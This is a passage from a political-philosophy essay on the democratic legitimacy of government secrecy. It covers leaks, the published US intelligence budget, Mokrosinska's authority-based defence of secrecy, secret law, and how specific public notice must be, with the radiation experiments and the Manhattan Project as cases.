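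Shafer believes that Snowden did the public a service, so he takes this result as proof that the conditions are too restrictive. On his reading, the conditions also forbid some leaks that would help enforce the publicity test. All three branches of government can approve a secret programme without the public ever having had a chance to decide on it. Gutmann and Thompson would object to that secrecy even if every official had obeyed the law. If Sagar's first condition covers only unlawful or unauthorized conduct, it would forbid an official to reveal the programme, and citizens would remain unaware of it.

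The condition about public safety is also hard to apply because an official weighing a leak has to rely partly on her own government's predictions of harm, which can be badly wrong. Shafer recalls that in 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, predicting irreparable harm. Another publication soon printed similar information, and the harm never came. In 1971 the government's lawyer Erwin Griswold told the Supreme Court that publishing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the Vietnam War, would gravely damage national security. He wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of such a threat. These are only two cases, and Shafer accepts that leaks about codes or troop positions can kill people.

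Posner raises the same uncertainty as an objection to the system as a whole. Sagar defends an "unruly contest" between presidents and the press, and would change the law only if leaks stopped completely or the government began "to hemorrhage state secrets". Posner asks how anyone could recognize a hemorrhage. Judging whether there are too many leaks requires knowing what damage they do, and the government may keep that secret to avoid further damage. Posner suspects that Sagar is content with the present balance partly because it is the status quo.

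Goldsmith, a former Justice Department official, thinks the public has in effect accepted leaks, since neither Congress nor presidents have cracked down on journalists. Sagar answers that governments rarely explain what harm a leak has done, so citizens have seen only one side of the trade-off and can't have approved it. This resembles Gutmann and Thompson's objection to imagined consent, applied to leakers. Sagar would rather have a well-funded, bipartisan organization monitor the press and criticize reckless reporting. He also suggests that presidents could earn trust by sharing secrets with political opponents, as Franklin Roosevelt did when he put Republicans in charge of the army and navy departments. Neither proposal gives citizens a say in whether officials keep a particular secret.

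Pozen agrees that leaks have revealed important things but thinks they are a poor substitute for disclosure laws because they are "too unreliable, partial, and belated". Leaks from the Bush years support his point about delay. The *Washington Post* revealed the CIA's secret prisons in late 2005, perhaps four years after the agency had set them up. A Justice Department opinion that the law against torture did not restrain the president in wartime leaked nearly two years after it was written. The *New York Times* knew about the warrantless surveillance but, as Posner recounts, held the story for a year at the government's request and published it only when its reporter was about to put it in a book. The disclosure was also partial, since the government still hadn't released the legal analysis behind the surveillance when Pozen was writing.

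Pozen wants Congress to make second-order publicity a legal duty. He cites the law professor Heidi Kitrosser's proposal that presidents publish a notice whenever they change or waive a published executive order. Pozen acknowledges that an official could ignore such a law without outsiders ever finding out. But she would be breaking the law, and Congress, the courts and the public would have stronger grounds to act if they found out.

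The surveillance programme suggests that neither disclosure laws nor leaks are enough on their own. A 1978 law already required the government to go to a special court for this kind of surveillance, but officials secretly bypassed the court, and it took a leak to reveal this. Without the law, the leak would have shown only a controversial policy. In 2008 Congress required the Attorney General to give several committees the court's significant interpretations of the law. This increased second-order disclosure, but to legislators and not to the public.

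### The intelligence budget

Sagar's main evidence that officials can evade a demand for reasons is the American intelligence budget. The US Constitution requires the government to account publicly for its spending, but Sagar reported in 2007 that officials had for half a century refused requests for even the most general information about what the intelligence agencies cost. That was slightly too strong, since the CIA released the totals for 1997 and 1998 before refusing again. William Colby, a former head of the agency, had told Congress why officials resisted. He said a single figure would start a debate about what it included and why it had gone up or down, and "you will very shortly get into a description of the details of our ...".

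Aftergood sued the CIA for budget information, and in 2005 the judge rejected his view that disclosure would be harmless because the intelligence director was "statutorily entrusted with making that decision, not the plaintiff". This was the arrangement Sagar had described, in which the people who wanted to keep the secret also decided how dangerous it would be to reveal it.

Congress changed the arrangement in 2007, the year Sagar's article appeared. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 had recommended publishing the intelligence budget. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the 2007 law implemented this recommendation by requiring the director to disclose the total within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. The first annual announcement was *DNI releases budget figure for National Intelligence Program* (2007). Since February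 2011, the director has also published the amount the administration requests from Congress.

The total was $71.7 billion in fiscal year 2023 and $76.5 billion in 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI, DOD Disclose FY24 Appropriated Budget for Intel Programs*. It fell to $73.3 billion in 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The law requires the 2026 figure to be disclosed by the end of October 2026. The administration has asked for $81.9 billion for 2027, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). Military intelligence has a separate budget, which was $29.8 billion in 2024.

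Colby's warning has not come true in the way he meant. The total fell by $3.2 billion between 2024 and 2025, the kind of change he feared would raise questions, but ODNI announced the new figure without explaining it. In both of its recent announcements, ODNI said it would disclose nothing more about the programme's budget apart from unclassified appropriations. After nearly two decades of publishing annual figures, officials can still stop at the total. The *Washington Post* published a much fuller account, broken down by agency, in August 2013, but it got the breakdown from Snowden's documents, not because the published total had forced officials to release it.

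Nobody outside the government can rule out that publishing the totals does some hidden harm, but officials no longer seem to fear it. When the Pentagon published its $33.6 billion request for military intelligence in 2025, The Dallas Express reported that defence officials had decided the overall figure posed no risk to classified activities.

The episode counts against Sagar's assumption that the executive must always be the one to judge how much harm disclosure would do. The executive had that power over the budget because a statute granted it, and Congress could pass another. Aftergood makes a similar point in his review, which lists budget secrecy among the barriers to disclosure that Congress has removed.

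The budget was an unusually easy secret to legislate about, though. As Pozen points out, it was never an especially deep secret, because everybody knew it existed and many people knew roughly what it covered. Congress could specify exactly which figure to publish and by what date, and anyone can check each autumn whether it has appeared.

The public also learns very little from it. The budget process covers all 18 components of the American intelligence community (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but the public sees only one number for the whole programme. Legislators can see more, including the classified annex to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Report 119-51*, on the bill to authorize intelligence spending for 2026. A citizen who knows that the total was $73.3 billion can argue about whether the country spends too much on intelligence, but she can't tell whether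 any of the money paid for secret prisons or for reading her email. Sagar's prediction that officials would retreat into generalities has therefore held up better than his claim that they could refuse to disclose anything.

A law that required officials to announce every new kind of secret programme would give citizens much more to judge, but it would be far harder to enforce. Everybody can see that the director has broken the law if the budget figure is missing in November, but if a year passes without an announcement, citizens can't tell whether there was nothing to announce or somebody withheld it.

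## Two rival accounts: authorised office and strict publicity

Mokrosinska, a political philosopher at Leiden University, thinks citizens can authorize official secrecy without knowing what is withheld. In her view, they authorize an office and the rules under which it decides, and a decision made under those rules can have authority even if they never learn what it was. By contrast, other writers hold that a government may not hide certain things, above all its laws, even if the public has agreed to let it.

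### Authority without regard to content

Suppose the town council sets the speed limit on the main road at thirty miles an hour. A driver thinks forty would be just as safe, and she may be right, but she still has to keep to thirty because the council had the power to set the limit. Philosophers call this kind of authority content-independent, a term coined by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A decision binds people because of who made it and how, whatever they think of its merits.

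Democracies have a particular reason to work this way because their citizens disagree about what is just but still need one set of rules. If each driver obeyed only the limits she found sensible, the council's vote would have settled nothing. Mokrosinska draws on the political philosophers Thomas Christiano and Daniel Viehoff, who argue that when a fair procedure picks a scheme, people should follow it because the procedure picked it.

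Her argument for secrecy then runs as follows:

1. The authority of a policy does not depend on what citizens think of its content.
2. Citizens can therefore authorize a policy without examining its content.
3. If they need not examine the content, they need not know it.
4. This remains true when they don't know it because the government is hiding it.

Citizens must know the policy's pedigree, meaning which body made it and under what rules. The authority they grant has limits. Some are substantive, since a policy loses its authority if it violates justice, equality or citizens' privacy. Others are procedural, as when citizens specify the areas in which officials may classify information. There must also be some way to hold officials accountable for staying within these limits.

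Mokrosinska speaks of a state's right to secrecy and rejects a state's right to privacy, which the legal scholars Alan Westin and Andrew Murray had defended, because governments are accountable to their citizens. Private matters are nobody else's business, and a government can't tell its citizens that about its conduct, just as a stockbroker who loses a client's savings can't tell the client that the investments were a private affair. A right to secrecy, however, can come from the people the secret is kept from. If you ask a friend to plan your birthday party without telling you about it, she may hide the plans from you only because you asked her to.

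In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Mokrosinska argues that citizens have an obligation not to seek out or disclose what they have authorized the state to classify. Her view differs somewhat from that of Sagar, who relies on leaks. But the obligation holds only if the secret is within the limits of that authorization, and a reporter often can't find that out without seeking out the secret.

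The weakest part of the argument is the move from the second step to the third. A driver who dislikes the speed limit must obey it while it stands, but she can campaign to change it, and for that she has to know what it is. Content-independence explains why she should obey a rule she thinks mistaken, but not why she can do without knowing the rule. Mokrosinska can answer that campaigning belongs to accountability, which is separate from authorisation. But she also makes accountability a condition of democratic authority, so citizens would still need to know the rule.

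### What Mokrosinska keeps from Thompson

Mokrosinska presents her work as developing Thompson's claim that the same democratic values can support both openness and secrecy. She complains that he never makes clear which values he means. He appeals to accountability when he argues against secrecy, but to necessity and second-order publicity when he argues for it, and neither of these is the same as accountability. Her answer is that openness and secrecy both come from the relation between citizens and their representatives, in which citizens give representatives power and then judge how they use it.

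She rejects Thompson's view that second-order publicity helps citizens to authorise a secret policy by making up for what they don't know about its content. On her account, they never needed to know the content, so publicity about secrecy is "redundant" for this purpose.

She agrees that it helps with accountability but thinks it is not enough. Thompson himself admitted that people who judge a general policy often miss what is controversial about a particular use of it. She therefore adds later disclosure, which comes too late for most remedies, and overseers, who can act in time.

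Sagar objected that citizens can't tell whether overseers are doing their job. Mokrosinska replies with suggestions for how to design oversight. Germany's system rotates the chair between the majority and minority parties. A second body could review the first one's work, which would give the first a reason to behave well, and a committee with greater standing and its own subpoena power would depend less on the agencies' goodwill. These measures would probably make collusion harder, but they don't let citizens see whether it has happened. She concedes that a full reply would need a separate study.

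Mokrosinska's defence covers only shallow secrets, partly because she thinks authority depends on communication. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that "what cannot communicate with people cannot have authority over them". Christopher Kutz, in a 2009 article on secret law, similarly argued against secret government on the grounds that rules can't coordinate people who don't know them. Mokrosinska answers that an order to intelligence officers is addressed to them and can guide them even if nobody else has heard of it. But the restriction on access requires citizens to keep out. They can obey it if the state has marked a programme as classified. If the programme is a deep secret, nobody has told them there is anything to keep out of, so the restriction has no authority over them.

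Her other reason is the familiar one that deep secrets escape accountability. The openness she demands is much like Thompson's, but it requires less of the government. Gutmann and Thompson want citizens to have a chance to decide on the policy itself, while Mokrosinska thinks it can be enough that they have authorised the office and its rules. On her view, an elected government with a public classification law could begin a new secret programme without a fresh debate, provided it acknowledged the programme, gave overseers access and respected the substantive limits.

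### Necessary but not authorized

*Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) examines the argument that a secret is legitimate if the state needs it. Poland appealed to the survival of the state when it refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons on its territory between 2002 and 2004. It said national security required silence, and its leaders saw the alliance with the United States as protection against Russia. Britain appealed to the government's ability to do its work when it refused to release the minutes of the March 2003 Cabinet meetings on military action in Iraq. The government said ministers must be able to challenge one another in private.

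Mokrosinska argues that the need for such secrets can't make them legitimate, not that they can never be legitimate.

Her opponents usually hold that officials owe citizens an account of what they do, whatever the benefits of silence, unless the danger passes some threshold. Mokrosinska borrows two objections to thresholds from Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon's work on torture. One is that thresholds slip, because somebody in government has to decide where they lie and each unforeseen danger is a reason to lower them. After the 2015 attack on the Bataclan theatre in Paris, the French government adopted emergency powers and soon used them against protests at the United Nations climate summit, putting activists under house arrest. In Britain, ministers could veto the release of Cabinet minutes only in exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner, the official responsible for information rights,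 observed that the most significant minutes would always look like an exceptional case.

The other objection is that a threshold changes the duty itself. If the law permitted torture in emergencies, officials would start to treat it as one option among others, when they ought not to consider it at all. This objection works less well for secrecy, because few people think that a decent official should never consider keeping a secret, and Mokrosinska herself gives secrecy a regular place in democratic government.

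Writing the exceptions into law runs into a similar difficulty. The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet asks us to list every emergency that would justify suspending the law, and then to imagine one that is not on the list. The government can say that this emergency is pressing enough to justify suspending the list. Legislators who foresee the problem tend to write vague powers, and judges tend to defer to the executive in a crisis. Mokrosinska concludes that necessity "escapes normative codification", because no rule can specify in advance what necessity will permit. She understands authority as having to rest on rules that do specify in advance what is permitted.

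She turns this conclusion against Gutmann and Thompson, who say that a necessary secret can be justified if the public has debated whether it is necessary. She thinks debate can't help if no rule could capture its result. This is a good objection to a blanket permission for whatever an emergency may require, but it is much less convincing about the police roster. Residents understand why the police need to hide the roster, and they can write a rule about rosters without foreseeing every other reason for secrecy. Gutmann and Thompson also treat necessity as only part of the justification, and the public still has to decide. Mokrosinska says something similar about her own account, in which officials may resort to secrecy because they think it necessary, but their authority comes from their office.

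Mokrosinska uses a distinction from the political theorist David Owen to assess an official who keeps an unauthorized secret and saves the country. A justification consists of reasons that people could give before the act. Vindication comes afterwards, if the community, all things considered, has no reason to regret what the official did, but the act is still wrong. In 2018 Mokrosinska had allowed that a deep secret like the Manhattan Project might be justified, though undemocratic. Under the later distinction, an official who violates basic principles out of necessity has no justification when she acts and can only hope for vindication.

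It is not obvious how a country would express this. Harel and Sharon suggest that prosecutors might decline a case or that the official might be pardoned, while others would leave the judgement to the public. Mokrosinska treats these as open questions in her latest statement of the argument, *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, March 2026). There she argues only against necessity and doesn't repeat her argument from authority.

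It is also unclear who determines whether the community would regret a secret. In 2022 she wrote that a secret may be vindicated if the community "would" not regret it. If an official can settle this by imagining the community's reaction, vindication has the same fault that Gutmann and Thompson found in imagined consent. If the community must actually react, somebody must first tell it what happened, so an official who wants vindication can't keep the secret for ever.

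### Why law may be a special case

A stricter view of publicity denies that agreeing to secrecy in advance always justifies it. David Luban's "The Publicity Principle" (1996) examines Kant's test, under which a principle must be able to survive exposure, even if people voted earlier to allow secrecy. Suppose residents let the mayor deal with troublemakers on the roads and agree not to ask how. He adopts a rule that the police should stop anyone who has signed a petition against him. He could never defend that rule in public, and the residents' agreement not to ask doesn't make it any more acceptable.

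Kutz objects to what secret government does to citizens. If I don't know what my state does, he writes, I cannot "understand myself either as in harmony or in dissonance with my polity" (quoted in Mokrosinska). He thinks this undermines the government's right to rule. A vote in favour of secret laws would not obviously help, because the people who voted for them still wouldn't know whether they agreed with the laws or ought to be ashamed of them.

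The legal philosopher Lon Fuller reached a similar position by reasoning from the nature of law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he set out eight principles that a system of rules must respect to count as law, one of which is that the rules be made known. Yet he allowed exceptions, such as when a legislature has to fund research on a new weapon in secret, and wrote that in such cases "we must bow to grim necessity". The example is mild, since a law that funds research doesn't tell ordinary citizens what to do. If Mokrosinska is right about necessity, his legislators could hope for vindication at most.

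Mokrosinska also cites Fuller in support of her own view. He remarked that most modern laws concern particular trades, so it hardly matters that the average citizen doesn't know them. But a baker who has never read the rules for pharmacists can look them up. Fuller's remark excuses ignorance of published law but doesn't justify concealing it. The same distinction weakens the fourth step of her argument, because citizens who choose not to look into a policy can later change their minds, an option they lose when the government hides it.

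Donohue (2019), in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, explains why law should not be secret even if the discussion behind it is. She accepts the usual case for closed discussion, but only until officials reach a decision. Hiding the resulting binding rule does nothing for candour and keeps the public from knowing how officials are using their power. She also doubts that a legal system that hides its law exists at all, even for legal positivists, who think that social facts, not moral merit, determine what counts as law. That seems too strong, since Raz, a leading positivist, thought secret laws were possible as long as somebody knew them. The better objection is that secret laws are real laws and people have to live under them.

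Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, makes this complaint in detail. He counts as law any general rule that officials treat as binding on themselves, even one in a memo or manual. Few people mind if a judge seals the warrant for one particular search, but they would object strongly if the rules about when the police may search were secret too. A driver stopped by the police can normally find out what the officer is allowed to do and object if he goes further, but if the rules are secret, she can't tell whether he is breaking them.

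American terrorist watch lists show how much this can matter. By one report, the government had listed about 680,000 people as known or suspected terrorists. People on the No-Fly List, which is part of the same system, cannot board a plane, and for years the government kept secret the rules for adding or removing a name. On Mokrosinska's reply to Kutz, those rules can still guide the officials they are meant for. Yet a traveller turned away at the airport bore the consequences of rules she could not know. Mokrosinska could still object that the rules violate a substantive limit, but her reply to Kutz does not address the traveller's complaint.

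Manes does not conclude that every secret law is equally bad. He proposes to judge each one on five scales:

1. How much does it affect people outside the government? Rules about whom a drone may kill matter far more than rules about servicing the drone.
2. Could somebody who had read the published law have guessed it?
3. How much detail about the rule has the government disclosed?
4. How long will the secrecy last?
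5. How deep is the secret, both within the executive and across the branches of government?

The second scale captures a harm that the others miss. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, passed after the 11 September 2001 attacks, let the government obtain things "relevant to an authorized investigation". A secret court interpreted those words as permitting the mass collection of Americans' telephone records. Anyone who read the statute would have misunderstood what the government could do. In a sense, she would have been worse off than someone who knew the rule was secret, because she had no reason to ask about it.

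The scales also suggest remedies short of full disclosure, such as publishing a rule but not the operations carried out under it. But they don't provide a way to combine the results. Two people could agree on where a law falls on all five scales and still disagree about whether it should stay secret, though they would know what they disagreed about.

Less respectably, officials sometimes keep a rule secret because they expect the public to reject it. Manes thinks they overestimate this danger. When secret programmes were revealed after 2001, Congress mostly kept them. It authorised the military commissions that the Supreme Court had struck down, ratified the warrantless surveillance, and protected the telephone companies that had helped. Torture was the main exception. This record suggests that officials could often have won approval if they had asked first, although a legislature may find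 it easier to approve a programme that is already running than to start one.

Manes is less strict than Kutz. He wants second-order publicity for law, meaning that public rules, adopted democratically and enforced by judges, would govern when law may be secret. He also wants courts to reject secret law that Congress has not clearly authorized.

### One secret programme, several verdicts

Suppose a parliament openly debates and passes a law that lets the intelligence service open letters connected with foreign sabotage. The service may hide its targets and methods. A committee with members from every party sees its files, and it must publish a full account after ten years. A year later the service's lawyers advise, in secret, that any letter from abroad might be connected with sabotage. Officers treat the advice as binding and start opening all foreign mail. They foil two plots. The committee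 knows and approves, but the public still believes that the service opens only suspicious letters.

Gutmann and Thompson could accept the original law but not what followed, because citizens had a chance to decide about suspicious letters but not about the rest. The account due after ten years will let citizens judge the programme, but their silence until then doesn't count as agreement. Schoenfeld might defend the service anyway if the sabotage threatened the country's survival, but two foiled plots don't establish that it did.

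Sagar could accept Gutmann and Thompson's verdict, but he worries that nobody is in a position to act on it, because the committee has approved the programme and a member who disagreed could not say so in public. Somebody in the sorting office would therefore have to call a newspaper. As in Snowden's case, the official approvals would leave it unclear whether the leaker was revealing an abuse.

Kutz objects because the advice is law, and he would still object if parliament had openly voted to let the service's lawyers reinterpret the statute in secret. Gutmann and Thompson would find that case harder to judge, because citizens would have had a chance to decide, though on a very vague proposal. Fuller's exception for weapons research doesn't easily cover a rule under which officers read private letters.

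The advice does badly on Manes's scales for its effects on the public and its novelty, but better for duration and depth, because of the ten-year limit and the committee. He could recommend publishing the advice with the targets and methods removed. Some saboteurs would then stop using the post, which is a drawback, though the original law had already given them a reason to be careful.

Mokrosinska comes closest to approving. A body with the power to decide has decided, the public knows that the service has a classified programme for opening mail, and the committee can hold the service to account. She does not treat citizens' ignorance of the advice as an objection in itself. She must still ask whether opening everybody's foreign letters breaches the limits her account sets, which include citizens' privacy. If it does, the service acted without authority and the foiled plots could at most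 vindicate it. If it doesn't, she can call the programme legitimate where Gutmann and Thompson cannot, and a reporter who learned of it would be obliged to keep it secret. This assumes that opening all foreign mail is a detail of the programme parliament announced. If it is a second programme, which nobody outside the service and the committee suspects, it is a deep secret and she has to reject it too.

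## How specific public notice must be

The intelligence service's programme of opening all foreign mail could be described as "opening letters to catch saboteurs" or as "reading every letter from abroad", and whether the public had notice of it depends on which description one uses. Pozen calls this the problem of specification. It is a serious problem for Gutmann and Thompson because their test gives no rule for separating a policy from its details.

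An official can nearly always find a description broad enough to cover what she did. Every employee knows that her boss will assess her at some point, so a closed meeting about her work can't come as a complete surprise. After 2001, everybody knew that the president was trying to defeat terrorists, and so in a sense had notice of whatever he did to them. But people find some secrets more surprising than others, and Pozen tries to explain why, without claiming a complete answer.

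### Depth as a scale

Pozen replaces Scheppele's sharp division between deep and shallow secrets with a scale for two reasons. First, some citizens have no inkling of a secret and some could guess most of it, but many fall in between because they have heard a rumour or noticed something odd, and no single extra fact turns a deep secret into a shallow one. Second, knowledge of a secret varies within a government as well as outside it. Some officials know the secret, others could find out if they tried, and most citizens neither know nor could find out, so the same secret may be deep for some people and shallow for others.

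Pozen therefore asks how deep a secret is for society as a whole. He looks at how many people know that officials are hiding something, what sorts of people they are and how much they know. He also considers when they find out, which raises the separate question of whether they can still act.

The number of people who know a secret matters partly because secrets known to few people tend to stay that way. Each additional person may let something slip, and people who know different parts can put them together. The kinds of people who know also matter, because fifty officers from one intelligence agency probably have similar training and aims. If lawyers, diplomats and legislators replace ten of them, the group stays the same size but now includes people whose job is to object. Pozen has no formula for counting types of people, but he is confident that a secret becomes shallower as more types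 learn of it.

How much people know about a secret includes whether they realize that something is missing, roughly what it concerns and how they might find out more. In Stalin's Soviet Union, everyone knew that certain acts could send a person to a labour camp, although no published list of those acts existed. Pozen counts such open secrets as extremely shallow by this measure, but recognizes that they damage a government's legitimacy in another way. People who had to deny what they knew about the camps could hardly campaign to close them.

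Pozen calls a secret shallow only if ordinary citizens know it exists and have "some ability to estimate its content". For example, drivers who have heard about unmarked cars can guess roughly what the police roster looks like. A deep secret is known only to a small group of similarly placed officials, and nobody else can learn about it, check it or influence it. A programme that Congress and the courts know about but the public doesn't falls in between.

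The scale doesn't solve the specification problem, because nobody can count the people who know a secret before deciding what the secret is.

### The radiation experiments

Gutmann and Thompson's example of a deep secret is the American government's radiation experiments on human beings during the Second World War. Pozen asks why the experiments count as one. Congress had publicly declared war, and everyone expected the president to devise military measures and hide some of them from the enemy. If the experiments were part of the war effort, citizens already knew that secrets of this general kind existed.

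He answers that they lacked effective notice. The public didn't know in advance which German cities the government would bomb, but could have predicted that there would be a list. But nothing in the declaration of war prepared people for radiation experiments on human subjects. The published rules for classifying documents can also fail to give effective notice. Americans expect the government to use them to protect the names of undercover agents, but officials can also use them to hide something the public believes it has forbidden. How deep a secret is therefore depends on what people could reasonably expect, as well as on the formal rules.

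This seems right, and the historical record strengthens it. Many of the experiments had little to do with the war, so a declaration of war in 1941 can hardly have given notice of them. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), an official inquiry, reported in 1995 that researchers working for the Manhattan Project had injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium, five with polonium and six with uranium. According to the Nuclear Museum, the injections began in April 1945 and continued until July 1947, almost two years after Japan surrendered. Researchers in Boston injected uranium into another eleven patients, all with terminal conditions, between 1953 and 1957.

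The patients had the best chance of finding out, but ACHRE concluded that, with the likely exception of the polonium group, they probably didn't know they were in experiments that could not benefit them. According to one second-hand account, doctors in California told patients that the new substance had properties like those of substances used to control growth. A patient who knew that the government had military secrets would have had no reason to connect them with her own treatment.

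The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Manhattan Project in January 1947 and decided to keep the plutonium injections secret. ACHRE found that the Commission's reasons appeared to be fear of lawsuits and of the public's reaction, not national security. Secrecy for those reasons fails Gutmann and Thompson's first condition, however one describes the experiments. The public learned about them only in the 1970s. ACHRE thought that the radiation had probably done less harm than the initial secrecy and the later failures to be honest about it (quoted in the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments*, 1995).

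The government could have given much better notice without helping an enemy. ACHRE accepted that security might have required officials to hide the names of classified substances, and noted that people had written to the commission to volunteer for radiation research. Officials could have announced that, to protect workers, they were using volunteers to study how the body retains certain dangerous materials. But to describe honestly what most of the doctors did, they would have had to admit that the patients didn't know about it.

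Officials can also use a broad description to hide more. In May 1947, the official H. A. Fidler recorded that the section that declassified documents was treating even routine checks on plant workers as "human experiments". His remark appears in notes to the inquiry's report published by the Department of Energy.

### The Manhattan Project

Pozen also applies the problem of specification to the atomic bomb. Once the country was at war, everyone could expect the government to develop new weapons, but hardly anyone outside science could have expected a nuclear one. Whether the project was a deep secret therefore depends on whether the secret is described as the development of new weapons or of a nuclear weapon.

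The project also began before a declaration of war could have given the public any notice. On 9 October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, President Franklin Roosevelt met Vannevar Bush, who directed government research. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without further permission. Atomic Archive lists five men as mainly responsible for broad policy: Bush, the chemist James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the army's chief of staff, General George Marshall.

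A larger group had to supply the money. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, explained to Stimson how the department had obtained it. Robert Patterson was Stimson's under secretary and wrote on 25 February, less than six months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The money came from sums Congress had voted for the Army Corps of Engineers and from a fund called "Expediting Production", which Patterson supervised. When the department needed more, it told a House subcommittee on military appropriations, in secret session, that a special project accounted for the large amounts, and described the project only in general terms. Stimson had spoken to the Speaker of the House and other leaders about a year earlier.

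According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, Congress authorized $800 million in 1944 through an innocuous clause, and only eight legislators knew what the money was for. This is consistent with Patterson's account because subcommittee members knew they were paying for a secret project, but most apparently didn't know it was a bomb.

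Other members had heard a good deal from their constituents. About 120,000 people worked at the sites, the department had struggled to recruit them, and there were rumours of waste and expensive housing. The Truman Committee investigated war spending for the Senate and was named after Senator Harry Truman, who was president by the time the United States used the bomb. It once decided to visit the site at Pasco, in Washington State, but the department refused.

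In February 1945 Patterson asked another House subcommittee for permission to transfer more money. He told its members that the president had ordered the project, that it was most important to winning the war, and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions, and nobody on the subcommittee expressed opposition.

Congressman Engel, who sat on the military subcommittee, was less patient. Patterson had talked him out of visiting a site the year before. Now Engel said he had a duty to ask what the department was doing with public money and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told him that he himself did not know what the project was, but that Bush and other highly qualified people supported it and some of the country's most capable companies were doing the work. Patterson then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of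 spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being.

In April 1945, General Groves, who ran the project, estimated for Secretary of War Stimson that each bomb would have the force of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). The public first heard of the project on 6 August, when Truman announced that the United States had bombed Hiroshima and had spent two billion dollars developing the weapon.

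The table lists four descriptions of the project, from most general to most specific, and for each, what a person who knew only that much could have questioned.

| Description | Who knew by spring 1945 | What they could question |
|---|---|---|
| Secret war research | Almost everybody | Nothing in particular |
| One secret project costing over a billion dollars | Some members of Congress; people near the sites knew parts of it | Waste, housing and the use of labour |
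| Development of an atomic weapon | Senior officials, some scientists and apparently eight legislators | Whether it would work and deserved its priority |
| A single bomb able to destroy a city | Those who had seen estimates like the one from Groves | Whether to build it, when to use it and who should decide |

Public notice went no further than "secret war research". The government didn't announce the project, and rumours of expensive housing don't amount to an announcement. Announcing a secret project that cost over a billion dollars would not have been enough either. Engel knew about such a project and had far more influence than an ordinary citizen, yet Patterson would offer him no more than the price of the roads. Engel could ask whether the government was spending money carelessly, but not whether it should have the kind of weapon it was building. Nor could he ask about the scientists'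 wartime calculation of whether an explosion might endanger the whole world.

A public notice can be specific about what a policy may do to people while revealing very little about how it works. In 1944, knowing that the new weapon was atomic might not have helped most people much, because a citizen with no scientific training could have imagined just a better artillery shell. The description that mattered to her was "a single bomb able to destroy a city", which she could have understood without knowing any physics.

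A defender of the secrecy could reply that the public already knew Allied bombers were destroying cities, and that the atomic bomb was a more efficient way of carrying out this known policy. That may be a fair description of the bomb's use against Japan. But Groves also told Stimson that the country's future would be much safer if it continued to lead in atomic weapons. That was a policy for the years after the war, and neither the declaration of war nor the bombing of German cities gave anyone notice of it.

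The number of people who knew the secret also depends on how the secret is described. If the secret is that a large hidden project existed, the 120,000 workers make it look rather shallow. If the secret is the power of the bomb, far fewer people knew it, and most of them were working to build it.

### Laws that make officials speak first

Pozen wants Congress to pass a disclosure law that would require officials to report certain decisions without being asked. Freedom of Information Act requests and lawsuits are not much use against a deep secret, because a requester has to describe the records she wants and a plaintiff has to know what to complain about.

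He suggests three ways to write such a law. It can require officials to disclose their general decisions, including the types of activity they have undertaken, their reasons and their legal authority, but not targets or sources. It can require them to give this general account to the public and the sensitive material to Congress. It can also require them to disclose how they interpret the law, since what a president believes he may legally do is a fair guide to what he will do. Sweden goes further and requires departments to keep an official register of the documents they produce.

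The law professor Neal Katyal has proposed requiring the president to notify Congress whenever he decides that a treaty does not apply to a conflict. Under that rule, the Bush administration would have had to report its decision that the Geneva Conventions did not prevent the CIA from holding detainees in secret prisons. The public heard only Vice President Dick Cheney's remark, soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that the government would have to "spend time in the shadows". Pozen thinks the remark may be the closest the administration came to giving advance notice. Listeners could expect something unpleasant, but they could not tell whether it would be wiretaps, assassinations or prisons.

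Reporting laws are limited mainly because Congress can't list in advance everything voters may later want to know. If it tries, the reports take a lot of work to write and read, and very strict rules could expose secrets that officials have good reason to keep. Most reports also come after the decision and are too general for close scrutiny.

Congress could reduce this difficulty if it defined reportable projects by their effects. A legislator in 1941 would probably not have thought of plutonium injections or nuclear fission, but she could have required officials to report any experiment on people who had not consented, or any weapon expected to kill tens of thousands at once. Such rules would still depend on officials to admit that a project met the description.

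Because reports are one-way, Pozen would also have officials explain and defend their plans to legislators before acting. American law already lets the president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders. In Pozen's view, such a secret is still deep if those eight can't effectively challenge it and nearly everyone else in Congress knows nothing about it. It becomes much shallower if many members understand the gist and the eight can represent them. The atomic bomb was probably closer to a deep secret, since Engel and his colleagues knew how much the project cost but not what it was.

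In *Secrecy and Separated Powers*, Kitrosser goes further, arguing from the same distinction that under the American constitution a secret must be "politically checkable" as well as shallow. Congress must be able to set rules for access through an open process, and the president may not override them by claiming a constitutional privilege. Engel's case shows why she adds this requirement. He knew there was a secret, but Patterson took his complaints seriously because Engel could demand an investigation and might cause trouble when the House debated the funding.

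### When people know and still can't object

Condon (2014), in *Illegal Secrets*, argues that a shallow secret can do as much damage as a deep one if it hides illegal conduct. Americans knew for years that their government was killing suspected terrorists with drones. They could not judge whether the killings were lawful, because that often depended on how officials chose and attacked their targets, and the government withheld both this information and the legal authority it claimed. Some of the publicity also came from selective leaks that served the officials who made them. In such cases, Condon says, making a deep secret shallow often gives citizens no new way to hold anyone to account.

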